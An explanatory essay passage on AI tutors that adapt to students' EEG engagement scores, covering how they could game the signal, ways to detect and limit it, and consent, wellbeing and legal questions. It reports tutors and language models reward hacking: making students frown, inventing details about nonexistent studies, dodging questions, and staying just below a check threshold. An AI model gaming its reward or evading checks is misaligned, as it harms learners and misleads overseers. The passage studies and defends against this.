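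**Absorption without learning.** A student listens, fascinated, to a story about a shipwreck and learns none of the navigation it was meant to teach. Her engagement is real, and the headband measures it correctly. *MC-CPO* calls this pattern "engagement–learning decoupling". The tutor is reward hacking if the designers wanted learning and training led it to prefer such stories, but not if they sold the product as entertainment. One lesson isn't enough to judge, because a student who loves the story may come back next week and learn to navigate.

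Suppose an AI tutor keeps a student working at the edge of her ability for two hours a day. Her engagement score is high and she does well on a test a month later, but she is worn out every evening. If the designers' only goal was learning, this is not reward hacking, because she learned as well as scoring high. If their goal also included her wellbeing, it is reward hacking, because the tutor achieved a high score while harming her wellbeing, which the score did not measure.

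Whether the tutor's behavior counts as reward hacking therefore depends on what its designers intended, but the student is tired either way. Carroll and colleagues' work on manipulation cites a definition of harm that does not refer to the designers' goals. Under this definition, an action harms a person if they would have been better off overall without it. A tutor could therefore harm this student even while teaching her exactly what its designers intended.

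## How to tell a gamed signal from real engagement

Suppose a school has used an EEG-trained tutor for a term, and its students' average engagement score has risen from 0.50 to 0.60. The students may be paying closer attention, or they may be frowning more or struggling with worse explanations. An evaluator can distinguish these possibilities with tests, starting with the easiest to run.

Neurofeedback researchers have agreed on standards for a similar problem. *Consensus on the reporting and experimental design of clinical and cognitive-behavioural neurofeedback studies* (Ros, Enriquez-Geppert and colleagues, 2020) presents the CRED-nf checklist, which has 23 items, 15 of them essential. The checklist began as an "adversarial collaboration", a joint project between people who disagree. *The Potential of Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy-Based Neurofeedback*, a review of studies that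 measured blood flow with light, found that the studies met an average of 63% of the essential items. In the review of neurofeedback for post-traumatic stress disorder, the three trials with the largest effects followed the checklist least, so a large effect from a loosely run study of a tutor deserves extra suspicion.

### Muscles and eyes

The evaluator should first find out whether the extra 0.10 came from the brain. Electrodes on the jaw and forehead record muscle tension directly, and electrodes beside the eyes record blinks and eye movements. An ordinary headband has neither, so this check requires a separate session with a sample of students.

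Ros and colleagues consider it essential to report how a study corrected for artifacts, and they encourage researchers to compare artifacts between groups. For a tutor, the comparison may matter more than the correction, because a tutor that has learned to make students frown will cause more muscle activity than an ordinary one. If students show the same amount of muscle activity with both tutors, it is unlikely to explain the higher engagement score.

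If the amounts of muscle activity differ, the evaluator can limit the comparison to moments when they are similar. Brouwer and colleagues describe a visual search study that controlled for eye movements this way, comparing only glances that followed movements of the same length and direction. If the trained tutor's lead shrank from 0.10 to 0.02 in the matched moments, four-fifths of it would be associated with muscle activity, though some of that could still reflect real effort. A tutor that raises the score by confusing students would still pass this test if the increase came from their brains rather than their muscles.

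### A second measure that the tutor never sees

Recent work on language models shows how a second measure can expose gaming. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, using a cheap AI judge's scores as the reward. Every 20 training steps, this judge and a stronger one not used in training graded the same answers to a separate set of questions. On the medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%.

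The evaluator should look for the point where the two judges' curves separate. A gap between the scores is weak evidence of gaming, because the stronger judge may be stricter. Constant strictness would lower that judge's whole curve by the same amount, so it could not turn a rise into a fall. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the curves could also separate if a judge's errors change as the model changes, so they checked which criteria the training judge had wrongly credited.

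For a tutor, the second measure could be the student's answers to two short questions at the end of each lesson. It should not come from the same headband as the first, because a frown could raise both measures. Developers must also not use it to train the tutor or to choose between versions, or it will become a target too.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, turn the comparison into a number:

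unsupported share = 1 − (gain in the second measure) / (gain in the reward),

with both gains in standard deviations. If the engagement score rises by 0.5 and the students' answers improve by 0.05, the unsupported share is 0.9. This figure needs a baseline, because even useful attention doesn't improve answers one for one. If engagement and answers had a correlation of 0.3 before training, a rise of 0.5 might bring an improvement of only 0.15 without any gaming, and the share would be 0.7. The warning sign is the increase from 0.7 to 0.9.

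In Wang, Du and colleagues' experiments, between 41% and 66% of the gain in reward was unsupported, yet true quality mostly leveled off rather than falling. An evaluator who waits for students' answers to get worse may therefore miss the problem. The researchers calculated the unsupported share only when the reward had risen by at least 0.25 standard deviations, because the share is unstable for smaller gains. NeuroChat's effect, about 0.2 standard deviations, would be too small for this calculation.

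Someone also has to read the tutor's replies. Two of the study's reward models were equally accurate but produced opposite faults. With the first, the trained models invented details about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in at least 97% of tests. With the second, they often avoided answering factual questions, typically by explaining how to look up the answer. Tutors trained on two equally accurate EEG decoders could likewise develop quite different bad habits.

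Watching the training process is a poor substitute for an outside measure. In *EvalStop* (2026), a method that stopped training when the loss leveled off caught only 38% of runs with reward hacking and also stopped a quarter of the healthy ones.

### Delayed and transfer tests

The EEG tutoring studies described earlier mostly tested students straight after the lesson, which is a weak check. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines performance as what people can do during practice or just after it, and learning as a lasting change that supports later memory and use in new situations. The same teaching method can improve one and harm the other.

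In *Test-enhanced learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006), students read a passage and then either reread it or wrote down what they remembered, without feedback. Those who reread it recalled more five minutes later, but those who tested themselves recalled more after two days and after a week. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a similar reversal in maths. Students who practiced calculating the volumes of four kinds of shape one kind at a time solved more practice problems than students who practiced them in mixed order, but did worse a week later.

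Even a short rest can change the result. In *Spaced practice and reactive inhibition have limited or no effects*, people who practiced a sequence of key presses with few breaks ended training well behind those who had more breaks. After fifteen minutes' rest, the two groups did equally well.

Recent research on mixed practice supports the distinction but shows its limits. In *Contextual interference effects on volleyball serve acquisition*, the group that practiced in blocks scored highest at the end of training and lowest on later tests of memory and transfer. But Czyż, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *High contextual interference improves retention in motor learning*, combined 54 studies and found that the benefit of mixed practice for later memory was almost negligible outside the laboratory and not significant in people under 18. *Whether Interleaving or Blocking Is More Effective for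 Long-Term Learning* reports that mixed practice often has about the same advantage on immediate and delayed tests. An immediate quiz may therefore be accurate, but the evaluator can't know that without a delayed test.

A quiz without help is still a better test of learning than students' work with the tutor. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used AI scored 0.89 on a programming task, compared with 0.69 for those who worked alone. But they remembered less on a quiz straight afterwards (0.41 compared with 0.53). The gap was about the same 48 hours later, so the immediate quiz was a better guide to what students retained than the misleading task scores.

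A delayed test of a history tutor should include transfer questions, such as one asking students to explain the causes of a rebellion the tutor never covered. An immediate quiz can change the delayed result, because recalling material strengthens memory. The evaluator can avoid this by randomly assigning half the questions to the quiz and the rest to the delayed test.

### Another learner's signal

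As with the storytelling robot, better results could still come from livelier teaching rather than from the brain signal. The evaluator therefore needs a yoked control, a group whose tutor adapts just as much but to someone else's signal. *Attentional bias modification in depression through gaze contingencies and regulatory control* describes one for a training program that tracks people's eyes. Control participants see the images for the same total time, but the timing does not depend on where they look.

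A tutor could use Ana's engagement scores from Tuesday to control Ben's lesson on Wednesday. The same scores would prompt it to switch between stories and compact explanations, but the timing would be unrelated to Ben's attention. The tutor would still read Ben's messages, so only the link to his own brain signal would be missing.

Students and teachers should not know who is in which group, and the evaluator should ask them to guess at the end, because people notice when a device isn't responding to them, as the AttentivU participant did with the scarf. In one neurofeedback trial that Ros and colleagues cite, only 32% of the children and 24% of the parents guessed correctly. The checklist also lists as essential a comparison of the groups with each other, not only with their own starting points, since all of them may improve.

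*Can neurofeedback provide evidence of direct brain-behavior causality?* (Kvamme, Ros and Overgaard, 2022) discusses a limit of this control. A control group can confirm that feedback changed both brain activity and thinking, but not that the targeted activity caused the change in thinking, because other activity may have changed at the same time. Similarly, Ana might learn more when the tutor uses her own signal because the signal picks up the tension in her forehead when she is confused. A school might not care why she learns more, but a developer should, because a tutor trained to raise the score would learn to cause the tension it had previously responded to.

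It is also useful to compare an EEG-adaptive tutor with one that adapts to something easier to measure. *Online EEG-Based Workload Adaptation of an Arithmetic Learning Environment* did this using a tutor that adapted to students' errors. The 13 students who used the EEG version improved from an average of 1.54 correct answers out of 11 to 5.08, but that improvement alone doesn't show whether EEG was worth using.

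### Switching the adaptation off

Finally, the evaluator can turn the adaptation off and test how learners do without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, using an AI assistant that could give people the answers to fraction problems. They removed the assistant without warning after twelve problems. On the next three, people who had used it solved 57%, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 74%. The people who had used the assistant also skipped problems more often.

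In a second experiment, the researchers corrected a flaw in how they had excluded participants. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked solutions that disappeared at the same point, so that both groups lost something. The gap shrank to 71% against 77% but was still significant. An evaluator of a tutor should use a similar control, because students may do worse merely from losing something familiar. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) also warns that a drop straight after help ends may reflect lower motivation or the change in conditions, so the evaluator should test students again some weeks later.

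After using an EEG tutor, students could keep wearing their headbands for two weeks of ordinary lessons. If their engagement scores return to 0.50 but they still do well on tests, the tutor held their attention for a while and the knowledge lasted. If their engagement scores fall to 0.40 and they start skipping problems, they may have come to depend on the tutor, like the invented student who got used to cliffhangers.

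### Three groups, five possible results

Suppose the evaluator randomly assigns each student to a tutor that adapts to the student's own EEG signal, one that adapts to another student's signal, or one that does not adapt to EEG. Each cell of the table gives an invented average engagement score and the result of a test four weeks later.

| Pattern | Own signal | Another student's signal | No adaptation |
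|---|---|---|---|
| Useful adaptation | 0.60, 70% | 0.50, 62% | 0.50, 62% |
| Higher score only | 0.60, 62% | 0.50, 62% | 0.50, 62% |
| Livelier teaching | 0.60, 70% | 0.60, 70% | 0.50, 62% |
| Harm | 0.60, 55% | 0.50, 62% | 0.50, 62% |
| Better learning only | 0.50, 70% | 0.50, 62% | 0.50, 62% |

If responding to the student's own EEG signal improved learning, the evaluator should check whether the students whose engagement scores rose most also learned most. Ros and colleagues consider this kind of analysis essential. If those students did not learn most, the signal may have helped for a reason other than engagement.

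A higher engagement score with no extra learning suggests either gaming or attention that did not help. The muscle recordings and the tutor's replies may show which. An immediate quiz could miss the lack of lasting learning if, for example, a dramatic story helped the learner remember the facts for only an hour.

If the tutor works equally well using another student's EEG signal, the benefit came from the style of teaching, and the school doesn't need the headbands. If the engagement score rises while test results fall, the school should stop using the tutor.

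In the last row, students learn more although their engagement scores stay the same. The tutor may have used the signal to ease off when they were overloaded and push them when they were bored. Anyone looking only at the average score would wrongly reject the tutor.

These interpretations depend on having enough students. If test results have a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting an 8-point difference four times out of five takes about 55 students in each group, and detecting a 4-point difference takes about 220. With ten students in each group, useful adaptation could easily appear to raise the engagement score without improving test results.

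### Designs that leave less to gain from gaming

Developers can also give a tutor less reason to game the signal. They could use a low score only as a cue to ask the student whether the explanation makes sense, and let her answer decide what happens next. The tutor then gains nothing by raising the score. The drawback is needless interruptions. Suppose her mind wanders in 10 of 100 checks, and the detector catches 8 of those but also gives a false alarm in 18 of the other 90. Then 18 of the 26 questions interrupt her while she is following the lesson. Each takes only a few seconds, but enough of them would give her a reason to raise the score herself by clenching her jaw.

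A target range for the signal or a cap on its weight also limits what a tutor gains from a high score. But the range is hard to set for a particular student, and a tutor could still raise a low score into it by making her frown. With a low cap, the headband contributes little.

Yang and colleagues varied the reward by randomly leaving out 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick earned a reward every time. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with ordinary training and 16.4 points when they left out half the criteria. A tutor's developers could do the same with a mixture of brain signals, answers and ratings of the teaching, but these results suggest this would slow the gaming without stopping it.

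Another option is to check replies at random. Wang, Du and colleagues replaced the reward with a better measure for a random share of replies, and penalized those whose original reward was far too high. Mild penalties on 20% of replies worked better than penalties ten times as large on 2%, although the average penalty was the same. They also tried a fixed rule that checked only suspicious replies, and found early signs that the model was learning to stay just below the threshold. For a tutor, the better measure might be a short test, which would mean testing students on about a fifth of their lessons.

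Developers can also retrain the decoder as the tutor changes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found that repeatedly retraining a reward model on new human feedback tended to reduce overoptimization. Retraining a decoder would need new EEG recordings of students using the latest tutor, and evidence of whether those students were really engaged. It would also change what a score of 0.60 means, so developers would need to keep the old decoder to compare scores from one term to the next.

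Rewarding later learning deals most directly with the problem, but such rewards are sparse. A tutor that sends 30 replies per lesson, three times a week, will have sent 360 by the time of a test four weeks later. The test result doesn't show which replies helped, and the student's other lessons may also have affected it. A tutor can game tests too, for instance by drilling students on likely questions. Writing new questions for each test makes this harder but takes more work.

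A developer could instead use delayed tests only to choose between a few complete versions of the tutor. With one choice a month, the developer would have far fewer chances to select a trick by accident, but the teaching would also improve slowly.

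## Learner wellbeing, consent and the law

An AI tutor could measure a student's engagement accurately, teach her well and still make her life worse. She may feel watched, tire herself out, lose the chance to let her mind wander, or be given a label that doesn't fit her. A better decoder would prevent some of the false labels but do little about the other harms.

### The stress of monitoring

In *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 132 Australian university students videos of six imaginary learning systems. Two of the videos mentioned no monitoring. In the other four, the system tracked either the student's gaze to detect attention or her face to detect emotion. When she seemed to need help, the system either put a hint on the screen or announced that a teacher was on the way.

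| Average rating (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | No monitoring mentioned | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| It could make learning easier | 3.60 | 2.56 |
| It would distract me | 2.97 | 3.90 |
| I feel anxious about using it | 3.03 | 4.22 |
| I worry that it will flag me as struggling | 2.70 | 4.00 |

Monitoring significantly worsened every rating except the one on whether the system would help too much, eleven of the twelve in all. Students disliked gaze tracking and face reading about equally, so they seem to object to monitoring itself. They would probably dislike an EEG headband too, though the study did not include one. Students may mind monitoring less in practice than these ratings suggest. They all saw the two videos without monitoring first, which made the contrast easy to notice, and they might get used to a real system that helped them.

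In their written comments, 78 students mentioned anxiety or discomfort about constant monitoring. One expected to have to "act and force myself to look more attentive", and found that distracting. A nervous student wearing an EEG headband might try to look more attentive by tensing her forehead.

Students' anxiety also depended on who would find out that they were struggling. With monitoring, it averaged 3.93 when the system gave a private hint and 4.50 when it sent a teacher. Some students feared embarrassment in front of their classmates, and one suggested that the system should tell her that she was struggling and let her decide whether to take the hint. A tutor that hides the score from teachers and classmates would avoid part of this stress, but students would still feel some from knowing that a machine was monitoring them.

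### Headbands in a Chinese primary school

Children at a primary school in Jinhua, in eastern China, wore EEG headbands in ordinary lessons. The headbands were from BrainCo, then a startup based in Massachusetts. Wang, Hong and Tai (2019) described the trial for The Wall Street Journal in *China’s Efforts to Lead the Way in AI Start in Its Classrooms*. Pupils began with a two-minute meditation, then raced rockets on a screen that flew higher as their attention scores rose. They kept the headbands on for the lesson, while software sent alerts about their attention to the teacher's computer. A light on the front of each headband also showed the wearer's attention level to the whole room, according to the South China Morning Post's *Can brainwave-monitoring headbands help students focus?* Blue meant relaxed, yellow focused and red very focused.

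A teacher told the Journal that her pupils feel monitored and "feel the need to read louder". A sixth-grader said that when his parents saw low scores in the school's reports, they rolled their eyes or made him face the wall and reflect on his mistakes. He also said his grades had improved. The teacher's class rose two places in the test rankings for its year, but there was no comparison group, so the rise could easily be chance. If the headbands did raise grades, they may have done so partly by making children afraid of a low score.

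The school stopped using the headbands after a public outcry, but accounts of the trial conflict. In the South China Morning Post's *Chinese primary school stops using headbands to study pupils’ concentration levels*, a local education official said that parents had known about the headbands and had not objected. The same newspaper's *Chinese parents stop school from using brain-monitoring headbands on their kids* says that the trial ended at the parents' request, while Sixth Tone reported that education officials ordered the school to stop. BrainCo said that teachers saw only class averages and that parents were not allowed to see the reports, which contradicts the sixth-grader's account. If the company and a pupil disagree about who saw the scores, families could hardly have made an informed choice about who would see them.

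BrainCo kept selling to schools. In *The “Harvard” Startup That Became A “Little Dragon” in China*, Nardi, Patel and colleagues found a government contract, signed four years after the outcry, to supply headbands to pupils with special needs in Ningxia, a region in north-central China. In the contract, the product is called a "cognitive intervention system". In *China's BrainCo bets brain tech is a headband, not surgery*, Constantin (2026) describes such headbands as easier to scale and much harder to regulate than brain implants.

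Other Chinese projects now involve adults. In October 2026 the Yangtse Evening Post's *无创脑机接口进高校，“脑电头环”试解大学生专注力难题* reported on neurofeedback training at a vocational university in Nanjing. In sessions of about half an hour, students try to hold a ball steady on a screen by concentrating. These students can see their own signal and know the aim is to change it. The developers say the training works better after several revisions, but they have not yet brought in outside evaluators.

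### Tiredness, daydreams and unusual brains

Most of the EEG tutoring experiments described earlier lasted a single session, so they can't show how months of sustained effort would affect a child. Pupils get a good deal of unofficial rest in ordinary lessons. Suppose a pupil drifts off for six minutes in each of her five daily lessons. A tutor that caught every lapse would take away half an hour of rest a day, and her parents couldn't tell from her engagement score why she was exhausted. A tutor could also use the signal to suggest breaks. The Nanjing developers say their system already reduces training intensity as a student tires.

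Lapses in attention can be useful. A student reading about the Taiping Rebellion may look up from the page and imagine living in a besieged city. Alpha power often rises when people turn their attention inward, and more alpha lowers the engagement index, so the tutor might interrupt her just as she begins to think for herself. She may instead be thinking about lunch, but until now a teacher could not tell which, so children have had some privacy of thought even in strict classrooms.

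A score can also mislabel pupils whose EEG differs from most people's. The invented student from the earlier examples has an engagement index of 0.40 when she reads quietly, which gives her a score of 0.375. A classmate with the same beta and alpha power follows the lesson just as closely but always has a theta power of 12, so her index is 6 / (8 + 12) = 0.30 and her score is only 0.125. Medicines can also make a score too high. Benzodiazepines, which doctors prescribe for anxiety and some kinds of epilepsy, increase beta activity, so a drowsy child taking them could look absorbed.

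A personal scale like NeuroChat's would reduce this problem but not remove it. The students in the Australian study foresaw similar mistakes with cameras. An autistic student said that unusual facial expressions and eye contact would "trigger unnecessary attention", and another student worried that people with ADHD would be embarrassed. Each wrong reading wastes a minute of a lesson, and a year of them could convince a child or her teacher that she doesn't pay attention.

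### Learners who cannot easily say that they are lost

The same technology could help students whom teachers now overlook. Baradari and colleagues suggest that a tutor that reads engagement from the brain could suit people who don't know how to ask for what they need. A beginner may not know enough to say which step confused her, a shy child may not want to ask, and a child with little speech may have no quick way to ask. People who study alone might also benefit, since completion rates for large online courses are below 15%, according to figures Baradari and colleagues cite.

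Students in the Australian study liked the idea of private, timely hints as long as the videos did not mention monitoring. A child who dreads raising her hand might accept a headband to get such hints, and it would be wrong to assume that she values privacy more than help.

However, no study described here has tested whether an EEG tutor helps learners who struggle to communicate. Some of them have conditions that affect the EEG, so a decoder trained on other people may be least reliable for these learners, who need it most and are least able to tell the tutor when it is wrong. A fair trial would train the decoder on children with similar conditions and compare the headband with simpler tools, such as a large "I'm lost" button or a card to hold up.

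### What valid consent requires

Consent usually requires that people have the relevant information, understand it, are free to refuse and can withdraw later. A neuroadaptive tutor makes each condition harder to meet.

**Information.** A school can tell families what a headband records, but not everything that the recording might reveal. A student can skip a question on a questionnaire, but she can't choose which signals from her brain and face the EEG picks up. The recording may also reveal more over time. The Colorado Sun (2025) quotes Cathy Kipp, who sponsored Colorado's law on neural data, asking what people will be able to read from today's data five years from now. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, told Nardi and colleagues that newer AI may decode old raw recordings that earlier methods treated as noise. A school that deletes raw EEG after each lesson can make families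 a much firmer promise about what the data will reveal than a school that keeps it.

Families also need to know where the engagement score goes. Baradari and colleagues point out that EEG can identify individuals and write that their prototype does not transmit engagement data externally. But the prototype sends the score with each question to the company that runs the language model. A consent form should mention this transfer, even though the score reveals far less than raw EEG.

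Nobody can list in advance everything a tutor will do if it keeps learning. The developers of Meta's chatbot, for example, did not plan for it to say goodbye over and over. But a developer can state what the tutor's reward includes, what the tutor must never do and who checks its replies. The developer can also ask for consent again after any major change. Han and colleagues recommend this kind of renewable consent, which students can revise over time.

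An eight-year-old may believe that the headband reads her thoughts or that a low score means she is stupid. Adults make mistakes too, because people tend to trust brain data too readily. A signature is poor evidence that a family understands what it has agreed to. It would be better to ask the child and her parents to explain in their own words who sees the score, what the tutor does when it falls and how to switch it off.

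Schools and researchers usually ask a young child's parents for permission and the child for agreement, often called assent. Parental permission protects the child from a careless school or company, but not from the parents themselves. The boy in Jinhua faced the wall because of the scores his parents read. To protect a child like him, a school might keep the scores from his parents, but it would then be asking them to approve a measurement whose results they can't see.

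**Freedom to refuse.** If 28 of the 30 pupils in a compulsory class wear headbands, the other two have refused in public and may worry about annoying the teacher who marks their work. Pupils are free to refuse only if the school offers them the same lesson without the headband and doesn't treat refusal as bad behavior. Offering the same lesson is easy with a tutor like NeuroChat, because the chatbot can run with the EEG adaptation switched off. The evidence so far gives little reason to think that pupils who refused would learn less.

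In 2019 Sweden's data protection authority fined the municipality of Skellefteå 200,000 kronor after a school tested face recognition on 22 pupils to take attendance. The families had consented, but the authority decided that pupils depend too much on their school for such consent to be free.

In Jinhua, the official said that parents had not objected, which falls well short of consent. Wang and colleagues report that AI is often introduced into Chinese classrooms without formal permission from parents. The head of a company whose robots monitor kindergarten children told them that about 30% of the kindergartens had not informed parents about the analysis functions. Yet one mother in Jinhua said that she did not mind researchers using her child's brain data if it improved the technology. Some families would agree if asked, so it is hard to justify not asking them.

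**Ability to withdraw.** A student can't stop producing brain signals the way she can stop talking, so she needs a pause button or permission to take the headband off at any time without giving a reason. The school should not keep a record of her pauses, because if she pauses whenever she feels upset, a teacher who sees the record learns when she was upset. Withdrawing also can't undo any changes the tutor has already made in her.

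### What NeuroChat's participants did not know

NeuroChat's participants were paid adult volunteers who signed a consent form and knew they were wearing an EEG headband. They did not know that their engagement scores changed the chatbot's replies. The researchers labeled the switch for this function "Mood Mode", which would mean little to a participant who noticed it. The university's ethics board approved the study.

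Baradari and colleagues do not explain why they withheld this information, but there is a good scientific reason to. People who know that a chatbot is reading their brain may enjoy it more or try harder, so their ratings and engagement scores would reflect their expectations as well as the chatbot's replies.

US research rules allow an ethics board to approve incomplete disclosure if the risk is minimal, the study would otherwise be impracticable, and researchers tell participants the truth afterwards where appropriate. A study in which participants spend an afternoon with a chatbot that explains dinosaurs in a livelier style meets those conditions fairly well.

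A school that uses a tutor for everyday teaching can't rely on the same reasoning. It isn't running an experiment that disclosure would spoil, its pupils can't easily leave, and the tutor may influence them for years. Secrecy would also keep pupils from noticing problems. A pupil who knows that the tutor responds to her brain can tell someone that it becomes more dramatic whenever she relaxes, but without that knowledge she may only conclude that she finds history stressful.

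Even a school that wants to run a proper trial can be much more open than the NeuroChat study was. It can tell families that the tutor will respond to the child's own signal, to another child's signal or to neither, and that nobody will know which until the end. Families can then consent to not knowing, and the comparison remains fair.

### Four separate agreements

A school or company might want a learner to agree to four things, the first of which is wearing a headband. She could reasonably accept some and refuse others.

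| What she agrees to | What she needs to know | What happens if she stops |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | What the headband records, who sees it and how long they keep it | Recording ends, and the school can delete the data |
| Adaptation | That her signal changes the replies, and roughly how | The tutor goes back to ordinary replies |
| Being changed | Which lasting effects the tutor aims for, and which others are likely | Skills, habits and tastes remain |
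| Training | That her data will shape a model other people use | Deleting her recordings does not change the trained model |

NeuroChat's participants agreed to have their EEG measured, but they could not consent to the tutor adapting its replies to their engagement scores, because they didn't know it did this. A school could explain the adaptation fairly easily by showing a family the replies the tutor gives at low and high scores and letting them try the tutor with the headband off.

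Consent to being changed is the hardest to define, since all teaching changes people and schools don't ask for consent before teaching a child algebra. But parents know roughly how algebra will change their child and can see it happening. They can't foresee whether a tutor will leave her bored by books without cliffhangers, or train her brain signal without her knowledge, as covert neurofeedback has done in experiments. A school could reasonably ask for consent to the effects it intends, test for others with the headband off, and stop using the tutor if it finds harmful ones. It should not treat consent to the intended effects as permission for any others.

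Training a model on a learner's data mostly benefits other people, so it needs separate consent, and refusing should not affect whether she can use the tutor. Nardi and colleagues report that BrainCo's founder told a Chinese research firm in 2019 that the company had EEG data from more than 50,000 people, including over 6,000 students in Latin America, and had trained 90% of its models on data collected from its users. BrainCo now says that it deletes EEG data after each use, but a privacy policy on its website lists raw EEG among the data it collects. A former executive doubted that the company had collected much data, so the founder may have been boasting, but a parent could not have known which statement to believe.

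According to an archived version of the same interview, the founder also said that EEG data can't cross borders but models trained on it can. A family that consents to storage in its own country therefore doesn't control where models trained on its data end up. Developers could avoid much of this problem by training on recordings from paid adult volunteers, though a decoder trained on adults may work poorly for children.

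Regulators can sometimes make a company delete a model as well as the data used to build it. In 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made the company formerly known as Weight Watchers destroy algorithms it had built with data collected from children without proper parental consent. This remedy works only while someone can still trace which model used which data.

### The European ban on inferring emotions

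The strictest rule that applies to these tutors is the EU AI Act's ban on AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025 and covers systems that use biometric data, which the Act defines broadly enough to include physiological measurements such as EEG. It applies even if pupils or parents consent.

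It is less clear whether engagement counts as an emotion. The Act's preamble lists emotions such as happiness, anger, excitement and satisfaction, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, but mentions neither attention nor engagement. A school that used a decoder for satisfaction would therefore be breaking the rule, but one that used an engagement index could argue that the index measures attention rather than a feeling.

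The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines weaken that argument. Their examples of banned uses include a school using emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention. Under the guidelines, the ban does not cover software that only tracks where a student looks during an online exam, because such software does not infer emotion. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

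A European school would be taking a considerable legal risk by using NeuroChat, because its prompt describes the engagement score partly as arousal. The school would have a better defense if it used a tutor whose developer claimed to measure only mental workload, even if that tutor calculated the same ratio from the same electrodes. Legality would then depend heavily on how the developer describes the score, so regulators should also look at what the tutor does with it.

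Whether the ban applies also depends on who chose the tutor. Under the Commission's guidelines, it covers a language-learning app with emotion recognition if a school requires students to use it, but not if someone uses the app outside an educational institution. A parent could therefore buy a headband tutor for a child to use at home even if the child's school could not lawfully use it, and the child might have no more say at home than at school.

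Another rule in the Act bans subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The rule covers techniques that have this effect even if the company did not intend it. A related rule bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities that result from their age or disability.

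A tutor that frightened an anxious child into studying until she became ill might break these rules. One that wrote confusing passages or cliffhangers to raise her engagement score probably would not, because a wasted school term is hard to classify as significant harm, and it is hard to identify a decision she would have made differently. The Act therefore restricts how a tutor measures a student much more tightly than how it gradually changes her.

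Tutors not covered by these bans may still count as high-risk if they evaluate what students have learned, including when they use the results to steer the lessons. High-risk systems carry duties such as risk management and human oversight. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

### American laws on neural data and children

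The United States has no comparable ban, and Congress had not enacted any bill on neural data as of 2026, according to Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws*. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive uses, as Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, but only case by case. In September 2025 three Democratic senators introduced the MIND Act, which would direct the FTC to study how companies use neural data and recommend rules. Even if the act passed, its first effect would be a report, and schools would see no new restrictions for some time.

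States have moved faster, and Pluribus News counted five with neural data laws by mid-2026. Colorado and California passed theirs in 2024, Montana and Connecticut in 2025, and Vermont in 2026. Delaware's legislature had also passed a bill, but the governor had not yet signed it. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes a growing patchwork of further bills.

California and Colorado define neural data differently. California's definition covers information from measuring the central or peripheral nervous system but excludes anything inferred from non-neural sources, according to Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026). An attention score from a headband would therefore count as neural data, but the same score from a webcam would not. Colorado's definition covers only data that someone uses, or intends to use, to identify a person. A tutor that identifies learners by their login doesn't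 need to identify them from their brain waves, so its engagement scores may fall outside that definition.

The first four laws mostly treat the learner as a customer. *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (Collins, 2026), a briefing for Vermont's legislature, calls them critical protections for consumers who buy and use neurotechnology, but a pupil in a compulsory class hasn't bought anything. California gives people the right to limit a business's use of their neural data to what is reasonably necessary for the service, but a public school is not a business under that law. And if the service is a tutor that adapts to brain signals, reading them all day is arguably necessary. The Colorado Sun points out that the laws in Colorado, California and Montana are meant to protect the data, not to regulate the AI that uses it.

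Vermont went further with *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), which the governor approved in May. According to the law firm DRM's *Data Privacy, Technology and AI*, the act's rights include neural data privacy, freedom of thought and protection from unauthorized neurotechnological interventions. The version the House passed also aimed to stop electronic devices from bypassing people's conscious decision-making without their consent. That provision comes closest to covering a tutor that changes a student without her knowledge, although it is unclear whether a chatbot that writes to her in plain English bypasses her conscious decision-making. The act's declared purpose also concerns health care and human services, so a court might hesitate to apply it to a history lesson.

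Employees in some places may soon have clearer protection for their brain data than pupils. Johnson (2026) reports in *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* that California's lawmakers, companies and unions were disputing how employers could use workers' brain data. Unlike workers, pupils have no unions to bargain for them and depend mostly on parents and school boards, who may favour EEG headbands more than the pupils do.

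Older federal laws on children's data fill some of the gaps. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. The FTC has long allowed schools to consent in the parents' place when a company uses the data only for education. In its 2025 rule update, the FTC said that disclosing a child's information to other companies for AI training requires separate parental consent. That requirement covers part of the fourth agreement, but it doesn't apply when a tutoring company trains its own model without disclosing the data to anyone else.

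The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act gives parents the right to inspect the education records that a federally funded school keeps about their child. Stored engagement scores would probably count as education records. A US school that wanted to spare a child the Jinhua boy's punishment would therefore do better not to store the scores than to try to hide them from the child's parents.

### China's rules and the UNESCO recommendation

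China's Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect two years after the trial in Jinhua, treats all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive. A company needs a parent's consent to process it and must have special rules for doing so. A trial that relied on parents not objecting would be much harder to defend now. China's 2024 ethics guidelines on brain-computer interfaces also call for informed consent, but they cover research, not everyday use in schools. Under 2025 guidance from the Ministry of Education, primary school pupils should not use open-ended AI text generators on their own, which would rule out a tutor like NeuroChat for many of the children who wore BrainCo's headbands.

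These Chinese rules regulate who may collect data on a pupil's attention and with whose permission, but none of them bans measuring it outright. A parent who wants higher grades may readily give that permission.

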